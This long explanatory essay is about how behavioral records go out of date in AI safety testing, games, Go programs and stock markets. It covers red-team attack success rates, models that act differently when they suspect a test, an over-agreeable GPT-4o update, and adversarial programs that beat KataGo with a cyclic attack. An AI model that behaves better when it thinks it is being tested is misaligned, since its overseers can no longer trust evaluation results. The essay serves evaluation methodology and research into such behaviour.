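# When behavioral records go out of date: games, markets, security and AI evaluation

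## What a behavioral record shows and how it can go out of date

A behavioral record is a stored set of observations of what a player, attacker, market or AI model did and under what conditions. Chess players keep files of their opponents' openings, traders keep price histories, and AI developers keep safety test results. They all use these records to predict future behavior, and the predictions hold only while the recorded behavior continues. Predictions can fail when the rules change, an opponent learns, or a company replaces a system but keeps the old name. A record is stale if it was accurate when it was made but its predictions are now less accurate than its stated error allows.

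A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. In a hypothetical example, a red team makes 100 attempts each month to get an AI model to do something its developer forbids. Over five months, it succeeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times. The pooled attack success rate is 3%, or 15 successes in 500 attempts, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) of about 1.8% to 4.9%. The rate for the latest month alone is 5%.

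The counts are too small to show whether the apparent trend is real, so the developer can't tell from them which rate to use for next month. A model with a constant true rate of 3% would give five or more successes in about 18% of months. The latest month's interval runs from about 2.2% to 11.2%, which also includes 3%. The data are consistent with a model that has become several times easier to attack and with one that has not changed.

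### The conditions attached to a record

The counts mean little until the team states what it counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and what resources they have. It also depends on how the team adds up attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The paper describes a published comparison that set one attack method's 89% success rate, based on the best of 392 responses, against another's 31%, based on a single response. The red team's 3% would become about 78% if the team made 50 independent tries at each goal and counted the goal as achieved when any try succeeded.

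In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) asks researchers who test AI models to state the exact model or dated snapshot, the access route, the dates, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the tools and the judge that scored the answers. Few studies do this, and in a hand-picked set of 40, only seven identified the tested model precisely.

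The interface and settings used in a test can change the result. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held troubled 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-4o through the chat website and through the API, the interface that programs use. The model pointed users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. A safety record that omits the reasoning setting could therefore mislead anyone who runs the model with a different setting.

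### Sampling noise and drift

A prediction made from old data can go wrong in two ways. Write p_now for the true success rate today, p_avg for the average of the true rates over the recorded months, and p_obs for the rate the team observed. Then

|p_now − p_obs| ≤ |p_avg − p_obs| + |p_now − p_avg|

The term |p_avg − p_obs| is sampling noise, which arises because the team saw only 500 attempts. The term |p_now − p_avg| is drift error, which arises because the recorded months differ from today. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) builds its method on this split, and *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies it to discrete outcomes, of which success or failure is the simplest case. Sampling noise shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Drift error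 does not shrink this way, and it can grow as the team includes older records. If the true rate moves by at most Δ at each step, the bound on drift error over r steps grows in proportion to r × Δ.

Suppose the true monthly rates were 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The pooled record has a drift error of two percentage points, and more attempts in those months would not have reduced it. With 1,000 attempts a month and the same proportions, the team would have 150 successes in 5,000 and an interval of about 2.6% to 3.5%. That interval estimates the five-month average precisely, but it excludes the current rate of 5%.

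Adding older data can make the estimate worse. Suppose the team finds logs from five earlier months, each with one success in 100 attempts. The pooled result becomes 20 in 1,000, or 2%, with an interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. The interval is now narrower and further from 5%. A reader can't detect the problem from the printed figures, because the usual formula for the interval assumes a fixed rate and so accounts only for sampling noise.

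Discarding the old months makes the estimate noisier. The standard error, a measure of typical sampling noise, is about 0.8 percentage points for the pooled record and about 2.2 for the latest month. The section on weighting old results discusses how many months to keep.

### Changes in the cases and changes in the response

Drift itself comes in two kinds, and they call for different repairs. Let x be a case that arises and y what happens in that case. For the red team, x is an attack and y is success or failure. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, write the joint probability of the two as

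P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

where P(x) describes how often each case arises and P(y|x) how often each outcome follows in a given case. Either factor can change, or both.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), the standard survey of the field, illustrates this with a program that picks property news for a reader who wants an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style of the articles changes, but the reader still wants the same ones. This is a change in P(x), which the survey calls virtual drift. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the articles stay the same, but those about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwellings stop being relevant. This is a change in P(y|x), or real drift.

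A change in P(x) alone could produce the red team's whole series. Suppose plain requests succeed 1% of the time and long role-play attacks 6% of the time, and neither rate changes. In the first month, the team sends only plain requests and expects a 1% success rate. By the fifth month, 80 of its 100 attempts are role-play, so it expects 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%, even though the model has not changed. If the team logged the type of each attack, it can reweight all 500 old results to match the mix it expects next month, so the old data remain fully useful.

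Reweighting cannot repair a change in P(y|x). *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports how two versions of GPT-4 answered the same 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. Because the questions were identical, the difference had to come from how the models responded to them. The June version had largely stopped writing out its working, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters to about four.

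Real drift is also harder to detect. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), detecting it typically requires labeled data, meaning cases whose outcomes somebody has checked. A developer can notice a new mix of requests by reading the incoming traffic, but someone has to look at the model's answers to learn that it now answers an old request differently.

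### Four causes and what each leaves intact

The red team's count could be rising because the rules changed, the opponent adapted, the system was replaced or the subject recognizes the test. Each cause makes a different part of the record unreliable.

A rule change alters what an action earns or what counts as success. Suppose the developer tightens its usage policy, so that some answers it used to allow are now violations. The earlier transcripts are still valid, but the verdicts on them are out of date. A team can rescore the transcripts under the new policy if it kept them, but not if it kept only monthly totals. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such corrections are often infeasible unless the experimenters logged their data in great detail. In a game, when a publisher weakens a character, the character's old win rate becomes obsolete, but notes on how a particular opponent likes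 to play may still be useful. Rule changes are the easiest of the four causes to handle because they often come with an announcement and a date.

An attacker or a rival player changes methods, without announcing it, when the old one stops working. The record itself may cause the change, because a defender who reads the log and blocks the most common attack gives attackers a reason to stop using it. The old frequencies are then misleading, but the record still shows what the opponent can do and which methods worked against which defense. This is worth keeping because old methods can return. Gama and colleagues list recurrence among the normal patterns of drift, and an attacker has good reason to go back to an old method once the defender stops guarding against it.

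When a system is replaced, the old record may still be entirely correct about the earlier system, but users no longer reach that system. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, users found the model unusually agreeable, and the company rolled the change back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use the episode to separate the question of whether the tested system had the reported property from the question of whether someone who later uses the same model name reaches that system. They call a claim "unbound" when nobody can settle the second question, even if the original test was sound. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and saw its behavior reverse completely. Resellers can cause the same problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines third-party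 services that sell indirect access to well-known models, and warns that safety measurements made through an unverified endpoint may describe a different model from the one named in the study.

When a subject recognizes a test, the record accurately shows how it behaves when tested but is not a reliable guide to how it behaves in ordinary use. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for AI models that control robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Across models, however, such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation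 have no consequences. The gap between tested and ordinary behavior exists from the first day of testing, and it becomes drift when a later version is better at spotting tests than the one before. The section on how well tests predict deployment discusses this problem.

### Records that were wrong from the start

A record can also mislead when nothing has changed, most often because the sample is small. After its first month the red team had one success in 100 attempts, which fits any true rate from about 0.2% to 5.4%. If a developer announced a rate of 1% and then saw 5% in the fifth month, the increase would not by itself show that the model's defenses had weakened, because the first month's data were too few to establish the 1%. Kaplan raises the same doubt about a study that reports a rise in misbehavior from 0.4% to 0.9%, and proposes a null test that takes two samples from one unchanged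 model and measures how much their rates differ.

Selection is a more serious problem, because collecting more data in the same way won't reveal it. Suppose the team tries 20 phrasings of an attack, 100 times each, and every phrasing has a true success rate of 3%. The best of the 20 will show a rate of 6% or more about four times in five. If the team reports only that phrasing, its rate will probably be lower when they test it again, which will look like an improvement in the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) describes a version of this problem in research that uses language models as instruments, where researchers can adjust prompts and settings until they get the result they want.

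The choice of test cases can have the same effect. The first version of the GPT-4 study used only prime numbers. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. Both versions showed a change in behavior, but the primes-only test could not show how much ability had been lost.

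Overfitting is the corresponding fault in a rule built from the record. With only 15 successes to study, an analyst can easily find some feature that most of them share, such as a prompt length or a day of the week, and use it to predict success. The rule fits the past because the analyst chose it to fit. Testing it on observations that weren't used to build it will usually reveal this at once.

These faults need different remedies from staleness, and the remedies conflict. Adding data, including old data, helps with a small sample but can make a stale record worse, and dropping old data has the opposite effects. Neither corrects a biased selection, which needs a fresh sample chosen by a rule fixed in advance. A record's age does not show which fault it has. Iacono distinguishes the age of a tested model from whether a claim about it is still current. Iacono found three preprints posted on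 one day in July 2026 whose newest models were already 455 to 722 days old, but also notes that an old result may remain the best evidence about the system that was tested.

The most direct way to tell whether a record is out of date or was always wrong is to repeat the old test under the old conditions. If the old result comes back, the record was right and something has changed since. If it does not, and the gap is too large for noise, the record was probably wrong from the start. This check is possible only if the old system still exists. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own study of language models. Only one of seven claims and assumptions remained strongly supported, and the researchers found every failure by re-analyzing data they already had. When they tried to reach the models again in August 2026, ten of the fifteen they had named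 were no longer available, so the stored outputs are the only evidence left for those ten.

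## Competitive games: counter-strategies and rule changes

Competitive games produce unusually clean behavioral records because each match has known rules, known sides and a definite result. Popular online games also generate millions of matches. But a strategy's win rate can still go out of date when the mix of opponents changes, even if its strength against each opponent stays the same.

### A win rate depends on the field

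Suppose a game has three strategies, A, B and C. Strategy A beats B 60% of the time, loses to C 60% of the time and is even against itself. Those figures form A's row in the matchup table, which lists how often each strategy beats each other strategy. Write M(i, j) for how often strategy i beats strategy j, and x(j) for the share of players who use j. The win rate of strategy i is then

w(i) = Σ x(j) × M(i, j), summed over every strategy j.

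Suppose strategy A wins 50% of its games against itself, 60% against B and 40% against C. In a field of 20% A, 60% B and 20% C, it wins 0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 54% of its games. If the field moves to 20% A, 20% B and 60% C, its overall win rate falls to 46%, though no matchup has changed. This is the virtual drift described in the previous section, with opponents as the cases. Anyone who has the matchup table can correct for it by recalculating with the new shares.

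The corrected forecast is less precise. If A's record covers 500 games in the first field, only about 100 of them are against C, but those 100 games carry 60% of the weight in the corrected forecast. The forecast's standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the original win rate.

Players call the current mix of strategies the metagame, or "meta". *Metagaming and metagames in Esports* (Kokkinakis, York and colleagues, 2021) defines the term slightly more narrowly, as the popular strategies that players perceive to be the best. A game rarely has just one metagame, because the strong characters differ between skill levels and teams practice mostly against others in their region, often in private matches that never enter the public record.

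The formula also assumes that a strategy meets opponents in proportion to their share of the field. This assumption fails when players choose after seeing the other side's choices. In the team game Dota 2, the character Death Prophet won 68% of its matches at the highest skill level, but players picked it in only about 5.6% of matches. Kokkinakis and colleagues suggest that players may have saved it for situations that suited it, or that only a few specialists had mastered it. In either case, a newcomer who picked Death Prophet in every match should not have expected to win 68% of them.

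In some recorded matches, the players aren't trying to win. In a 2015 League of Legends playoff, two Chinese teams played a match whose loser would avoid the tournament favorite until the final. Both teams picked weak characters, and the winners looked disappointed.

### Why the field moves

Players copy strategies that win, and they look for strategies that beat the popular ones. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of the copying. In each round, a strategy's share grows or shrinks according to how its win rate compares with the average:

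new share of i = old share of i × w(i) / average win rate

The average win rate is always 50%, because every game has one winner and one loser. Take rock-paper-scissors, count a tie as half a win, and start with 60% of players on rock. Paper wins 70% of its games in that field, so its share rises from 20% to 28%. Scissors wins 30% and falls to 12%. Rock wins exactly 50% and stays where it is. Repeating the step gives these shares, rounded to whole percentages:

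| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 41 | 8 |
| 3 | 34 | 59 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 74 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 80 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 72 | 26 |
| 7 | 1 | 55 | 44 |
| 8 | 1 | 32 | 67 |

An analyst who ranked the strategies at the start would have put scissors last because it won 30% of its games. By round 5 it was winning 87%, even though its success rates against rock and against paper had not changed.

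Whether the field settles depends on the matchup table. If one strategy beats every other, copying spreads it until nearly everyone uses it, and the field stays there. Rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy, so the field keeps circling unless it is split equally among the three. The three growth factors always add up to 3, so their product is at most 1. The product of the three shares therefore shrinks in every round, and the swings get wider. If the shares change continuously instead of in steps, the product stays constant and the field repeats the same loop.

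In fictitious play, a model of countering, each player assumes that the opponent will use each move as often as in the whole past record, and picks the best reply to that mix. Suppose two players start with rock, follow this rule, and keep their current move when two replies look equally good. They both play rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and scissors 15 times. After these 46 rounds, the record is 22% rock, 33% paper and 46% scissors. From the first scissors run on, each run is only three rounds longer than the one before, so each makes up a smaller fraction of the record, and the shares of the three moves slowly approach one third each.

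The long-run average therefore settles although the players' current behavior never does. Someone who predicted the next move from the full record would do little better than chance, while someone who simply predicted a repeat of the last move would nearly always be right. (A player who picks each move at random one third of the time gives an opponent nothing to exploit. The section on deciding when to test again returns to such safe play.)

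Real players change strategies more slowly than players in these models, because a new strategy takes practice. Kokkinakis and colleagues describe a cycle in which players experiment after a rule change, converge on a few strong strategies, and stick with them until somebody finds a better one or the developer changes the rules again. A surprising choice shortly after a rule change probably means that players are still exploring. Six months later, it is more likely to be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to upset the established strategies.

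### When a patch changes the table

Developers change the rules of online games through patches, which are updates to the released software. A patch can change the matchup table itself, affecting even characters that the developer did not touch. In the example above, suppose that B beats C 60% of the time and that the field is 20% A, 60% B and 20% C. The developer then weakens A so that it only breaks even against B. A's win rate falls from 54% to 48%, and B's rises from 50% to 52%. Players then start to move away from A, which changes the characters' win rates again.

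Kica, La Manna and colleagues, in *Nerfs, Buffs and Bugs*, studied these effects in League of Legends, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls a character, or "champion". They collected 164 patches containing 7,710 changes, and sorted the changes with a keyword program and then by hand. They also sampled about 465,000 ranked North American games and calculated each champion's win rate under each patch. The median patch had 34 changes to gameplay and only 2 bug fixes. An old League of Legends record therefore comes from a game whose rules have since changed many times.

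Most champions won between 45% and 55% of their games. The average has to be close to 50%, since half the champions in every game lose, but extreme win rates were rarer than a normal distribution would produce. The researchers attribute this to the developer, Riot Games, which tends to strengthen champions that lose too often and weaken those that win too often. A very high win rate is therefore partly a sign that it will fall. The makers of the card game Magic Online also weakened a card named Lurrus after decks that used it passed a 55% win rate and became too common.

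The number of changes that strengthened or weakened a champion did not reliably predict its win rate. One patch gave Urgot eight improvements, and its win rate fell by 29.5%. Urgot's share of games had risen from 0.5% to 1%, and the researchers think many of the new users did not know how to play this unusual champion. Another patch weakened Kalista in three ways, and its win rate rose by 4.9%, perhaps because the same patch strengthened fighters that were good at killing Kalista's rivals. Gangplank's win rate also rose after a redesign that the researchers could not classify as better or worse from the patch notes.

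The study did not test these explanations, so they are plausible guesses. The Urgot case also rests on little data. If the sampled games were spread evenly over the 40 or more patches they cover, a champion with a 1% share would appear in only about 100 games per patch, so chance could explain part of the fall. *On the Impact of Software Patching on Gameplay*, a 2017 journal version by Claypool, Kica and colleagues, also concludes that an analyst has to read and interpret a patch's text to understand its effect.

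A full matchup table is impractical for a game like this. The 128 champions available at the time of the study could form about 265 million different teams of five, so nearly every cell in the table would be empty. Analysts need a way to apply what they know about one champion to another, and preferably from one patch to the next.

*Beyond the Meta* (Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues, 2023) tries to keep prediction models for Dota 2 usable after patches by describing characters through their design. Prediction models usually identify a character by an arbitrary number. That number stays the same when a patch gives the character new abilities, and a model trained on 100 characters has no input for the 101st. The researchers instead took the published properties of every ability, such as how much it slows an enemy, together with the character's basic attributes, and sorted the abilities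 into 68 groups. Each character is described by how many of its abilities fall in each group, and each team by the sum of its characters' counts. A new character can be described using the same groups, so the model needs no new input for it.

The researchers trained a neural network on professional matches from five patches to predict how many kills each team would score, given the two teams and the length of the match. The full data set had 61,254 matches. They tested the network on two later patches, one with a new character and one with a new type of character. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on unseen matches from the old patches, and 0.85 and 0.86 on the new ones.

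This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the usual method decays faster. The comparison network, which used character numbers, scored 0.50 on the old patches and 0.49 on the new ones. It had learned nothing useful to begin with, so the new patches could not make it much worse. The researchers also accept that a large enough redesign of the game could make the 68 groups obsolete. A description of a character's abilities covers what the rules allow, but players can change how they use that character without a patch.

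Another approach is to simulate the players. In *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes*, Saravanan and Guzdial (2024) simulated Pokémon Showdown, an online game played between teams of up to six creatures. One program assembles teams, favoring creatures that are popular and have strong basic statistics. Another plays the battles, and the popularity figures update as it goes. For each of four real cases in which the community had banned a single creature, they ran 450,000 simulated battles and compared the simulation's 40 most popular creatures with the real top 40 over the following three months.

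The simulation correctly predicted between 92.5% and 100% of the top 40. But deleting the banned creature from the old list and moving the others up predicted between 92.5% and 97.5%. The simulation was better by one creature in three of the four cases, and the two methods tied in the fourth. The researchers had tuned the team-building rule on one of the four cases, so that case is a weaker test.

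The simulation did better at estimating how far creatures would move in the popularity ranking overall. It did not predict which ones would rise and which would fall. The correlation between predicted and actual moves ranged from about −0.15 to 0.19, and none was statistically significant. All four bans came in stable periods and shifted the field only slightly, so the old list was hard to improve on. After a small change, last month's list with the banned creature removed is a good forecast and requires no simulation. The study did not test whether simulation would help after a large change, when a forecast would be much more useful.

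### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

A record can also mislead because it doesn't include opponents who have not appeared yet. The clearest example is the board game Go, whose rules did not change. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it.

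The attacking program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network to anticipate replies but had no access to the network's weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule limiting when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

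They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, or about 4,096 positions examined before each move. At that setting, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

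The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. This was surprising because some researchers had argued that such loops fade as players of a real game get stronger, and because idealized forms of self-play, including fictitious play, provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's actual training did not produce such a strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

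In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from cyclic positions. The existing attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended versions, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two defenses of their own. For the first defense, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer to see whether the original design caused the vulnerability.

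| Defended program | Win rate of an attacker trained against it | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows are not a ranking, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders searched to different depths. Each of the five attackers trained against a defended program and could still beat it often, using some form of the cyclic attack. At a lower search setting, the December 2023 network also lost 91% of games to an unrelated trick in which the network gave away two stones for no reason.

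The program from the nine-round experiment usually beat every earlier attacker it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that their defenses made new attacks harder to train but not impossible. A defended program's perfect score against last year's attacker is therefore good evidence that the old weakness is fixed, but gives little evidence of how the program will do against the next attacker.

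### What a record against ordinary opponents shows

KataGo's record before 2022 was, and still is, good evidence that the program would beat nearly anyone who played Go in the normal way. But the matchup table had no column for the cyclic attack, which had zero weight in the field because nobody had played it. More ordinary games could not have filled in that column. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

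A program's average win rate can stay high even after an attack on it appears. Suppose a program wins 99% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know the attack. If 1% of opponents know it, the program's overall win rate is still about 98%. That average is the right figure for predicting results against the same mix of opponents. But if an opponent is expected to study the program before choosing a strategy, evaluators need its lowest win rate against any strategy. They have to search for that strategy deliberately, because opponents who are just trying to play well may never find it.

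The conditions of play also limit what a record can show. In July 2026 the top-ranked human Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was a calm contest over territory, without the middle-game fighting that a large capture would involve. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game before winning the next two. Three games at a handicap are weak evidence of how the two would do on equal terms. They also don't show whether the 2026 version of KataGo is still open to a cyclic attack, since Shin does not seem to have tried one.

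### What to store

A single win rate leaves out the results against each opponent, which an analyst needs when something changes. Strategy A won 54% overall, beating B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. A strategy that breaks even with A and B and beats C 70% of the time would also have won 54% in that field. When the field moves to 60% C, A drops to 46% and the other strategy rises to 62%. An analyst who kept only the 54% could not tell which to expect. A player's rating has the same weakness, even in the systems described in the section on weighting old results, which let a rating's uncertainty grow with time.

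A useful record keeps matchup results, the composition of the field and the rules of play separate. The matchup table should give the number of games behind each win rate, so that later readers can tell a rate based on ten games from one based on ten thousand. Separate dated entries should record the composition of the field by region and skill level. The record of each game should include the version of the rules and any handicap, time limit or search setting.

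With the record in this form, each kind of change requires updating only part of it. When players switch strategies, the analyst keeps the table and updates the shares. When a patch alters one character, the analyst marks that character's row and column as doubtful, reads the patch notes for indirect effects, and collects new games for those cells first. When someone invents a new strategy, the analyst adds a row and column and leaves the cells blank until there are games to fill them. Filling the blank cells with a program's average win rate would have wrongly predicted that KataGo would almost certainly beat the cyclic attacker.

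## Financial markets: patterns that fade once traders know them

In financial markets, a behavioral record can become less useful because people use it. When traders find a pattern in past prices and trade on it, their trades move later prices and can weaken the pattern. Finance has unusually good data on this effect because researchers publish the patterns they find, and anyone can compare prices before and after publication.

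### How trading removes a pattern

Suppose stocks with a certain feature trade at $100 and are worth $105 on average a year later, while the rest of the market stays flat. Traders who know this buy the stocks now. Their buying gradually raises the price, leaving a smaller gain for each new buyer. At $103, the expected gain is 1.9%. If buying and selling cost 1%, and traders want about another 1% for the risk that the price falls instead, they stop there. The expected gain has shrunk from 5% to about 2%, and it stays at that size until trading becomes cheaper or less risky.

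*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models how AI adoption erodes trading signals. It starts from Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 argument that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it, so people would stop.

The record is most misleading while the price is adjusting. Investors who already held the stocks gain 3% within weeks as the price rises from $100 to $103. An analyst who adds those weeks to the record sees the pattern's returns improve just as the return for new buyers is falling. Penasse (2022), in *Understanding Alpha Decay*, warns that researchers may mistake such gains for evidence that a pattern will last. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) found that investment strategies launched after unusually strong runs later lost more of their performance than others did, although the same would happen if the strong runs had been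 partly luck.

### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much patterns shrink. They collected 97 predictors, features of companies or their shares that published studies had linked to later returns. One example is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently risen to keep rising. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If a predictor were worthless, these trades would earn about zero on average.

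They divided each predictor's history at the end of the original study's data and again at the month of publication. The last column of the table applies their estimated declines to a predictor that earned 10% a year in the original study.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline | Yearly return, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – | 10% |
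| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% | 7.4% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% | 4.2% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from the 31% and 55% drops in the simple averages.

Returns measured after the original sample ended but before publication help separate the effect of luck from the effect of publication. Journals prefer ideas that worked, so published returns include some luck, which does not carry over to new data. The average return was 26% below its original level between the sample's end and publication, and 58% below it after publication. Luck alone does not explain this pattern, because a return due entirely to luck would have vanished as soon as the sample ended. McLean and Pontiff attribute the extra 32 percentage points to traders who learned about the predictors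 from the publications.

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" treats the 26% fall in returns after the sample period but before publication as an upper bound on the effect of data mining and other statistical errors, because some traders read drafts and their trading also lowers returns in that period. By the same reasoning, the further 32-point fall after publication is a lower bound on the effect of informed trading. For a predictor that initially returned 10%, statistical error explains at most 2.6 points of the loss and informed trading at least 3.2.

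Both bounds are imprecise. The standard error on the first decline is about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 52%. The estimates also changed as the study grew. In a May 2013 draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two declines at about 10% and 35%. The evidence that returns fell further after publication is stronger, because chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two later periods only about 2% of the time.

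### Evidence that traders learned

McLean and Pontiff looked for signs that traders had learned from the papers by comparing how heavily investors sold short the stocks each predictor disfavored and those it favored. The gap was 0.14% of outstanding shares in the original sample. It was 0.17 percentage points wider between the end of that sample and publication, and 0.32 points wider after publication. The early increase suggests that some of the 26% decline came from trading rather than luck.

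Publication also changed which predictors moved together. Before publication, a predictor's returns tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished predictors. Afterward that link nearly disappeared, and its returns moved with those of published predictors instead, as if the same investors were trading all of them. Returns also stayed higher for predictors that relied on risky or hard-to-trade stocks. This would be expected if informed trading reduced the returns, but not if the original patterns were luck, which wouldn't depend on trading costs.

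The timing also suggests a cause other than luck. One month's return barely predicts the next, so a decline caused by luck should be complete within months. But average returns did not fall in the first 12 months after the original samples ended. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, found a smooth decline in a larger set of 207 predictors: about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten.

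*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) repeated the three-period test with 241 predictors in 39 countries. In the United States, the average monthly return fell from 0.74% to 0.47% to 0.29% across the three periods. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline after publication. Depending on how those markets are grouped, their average monthly returns were 0.37% to 0.48% in the original period and 0.42% to 0.56% after publication.

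Most of the original studies used American data, so returns in other countries and later years could not have influenced which predictors the researchers chose. The patterns also held abroad, which is good evidence that they were real. Jacobs and Müller conclude that even the American decline before publication was mostly caused by trading. It is less clear why traders who exploited a pattern in New York would leave it alone in London or Tokyo. Jacobs and Müller offer barriers to investing across borders as an explanation. When they looked only at large stocks with high past returns, they sometimes found a decline abroad as well, but it was usually smaller than the American one.

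### How much was luck

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols and selected those with statistically significant past returns. Those returns were due to luck, and the selected portfolios' average return afterward was about zero. Published predictors kept 53% of their original returns, so most of them cannot have been flukes of this kind.

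Statistics can also put a figure on the luck without waiting for new data. A predictor's t-statistic is its average return divided by the standard error. Noise alone gives t-statistics a variance of 1, so any larger spread reflects real differences between predictors. If true returns follow a bell curve centered on zero, then

real share of an observed return = 1 − 1 / Var(t)

Chen and Zimmermann estimate the variance at about 10 for all the ideas that finance researchers test, including unpublished ones. By this formula, about 10% of a typical published return is luck and the rest is real. Estimates of the share due to luck from more elaborate models range from 10% to 15%. Chen and Zimmermann therefore attribute about 12 percentage points of the 50% long-run decline to luck and the other 38 to genuine change.

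Other studies find a larger role for error. Linnainmaa and Roberts, whose work Jacobs and Müller describe, tested 36 accounting-based predictors on the years before and after the original samples. In both periods, average returns adjusted for market risk were about 60% lower than in the original samples. Traders in the earlier years could not have been reacting to papers that had not yet been written, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the lower returns to data mining. Chen and Zimmermann reply that the earlier markets had fewer of the small stocks and amateur investors on which many patterns may depend. A pattern could therefore have been weaker in those years even if it was real in the original sample.

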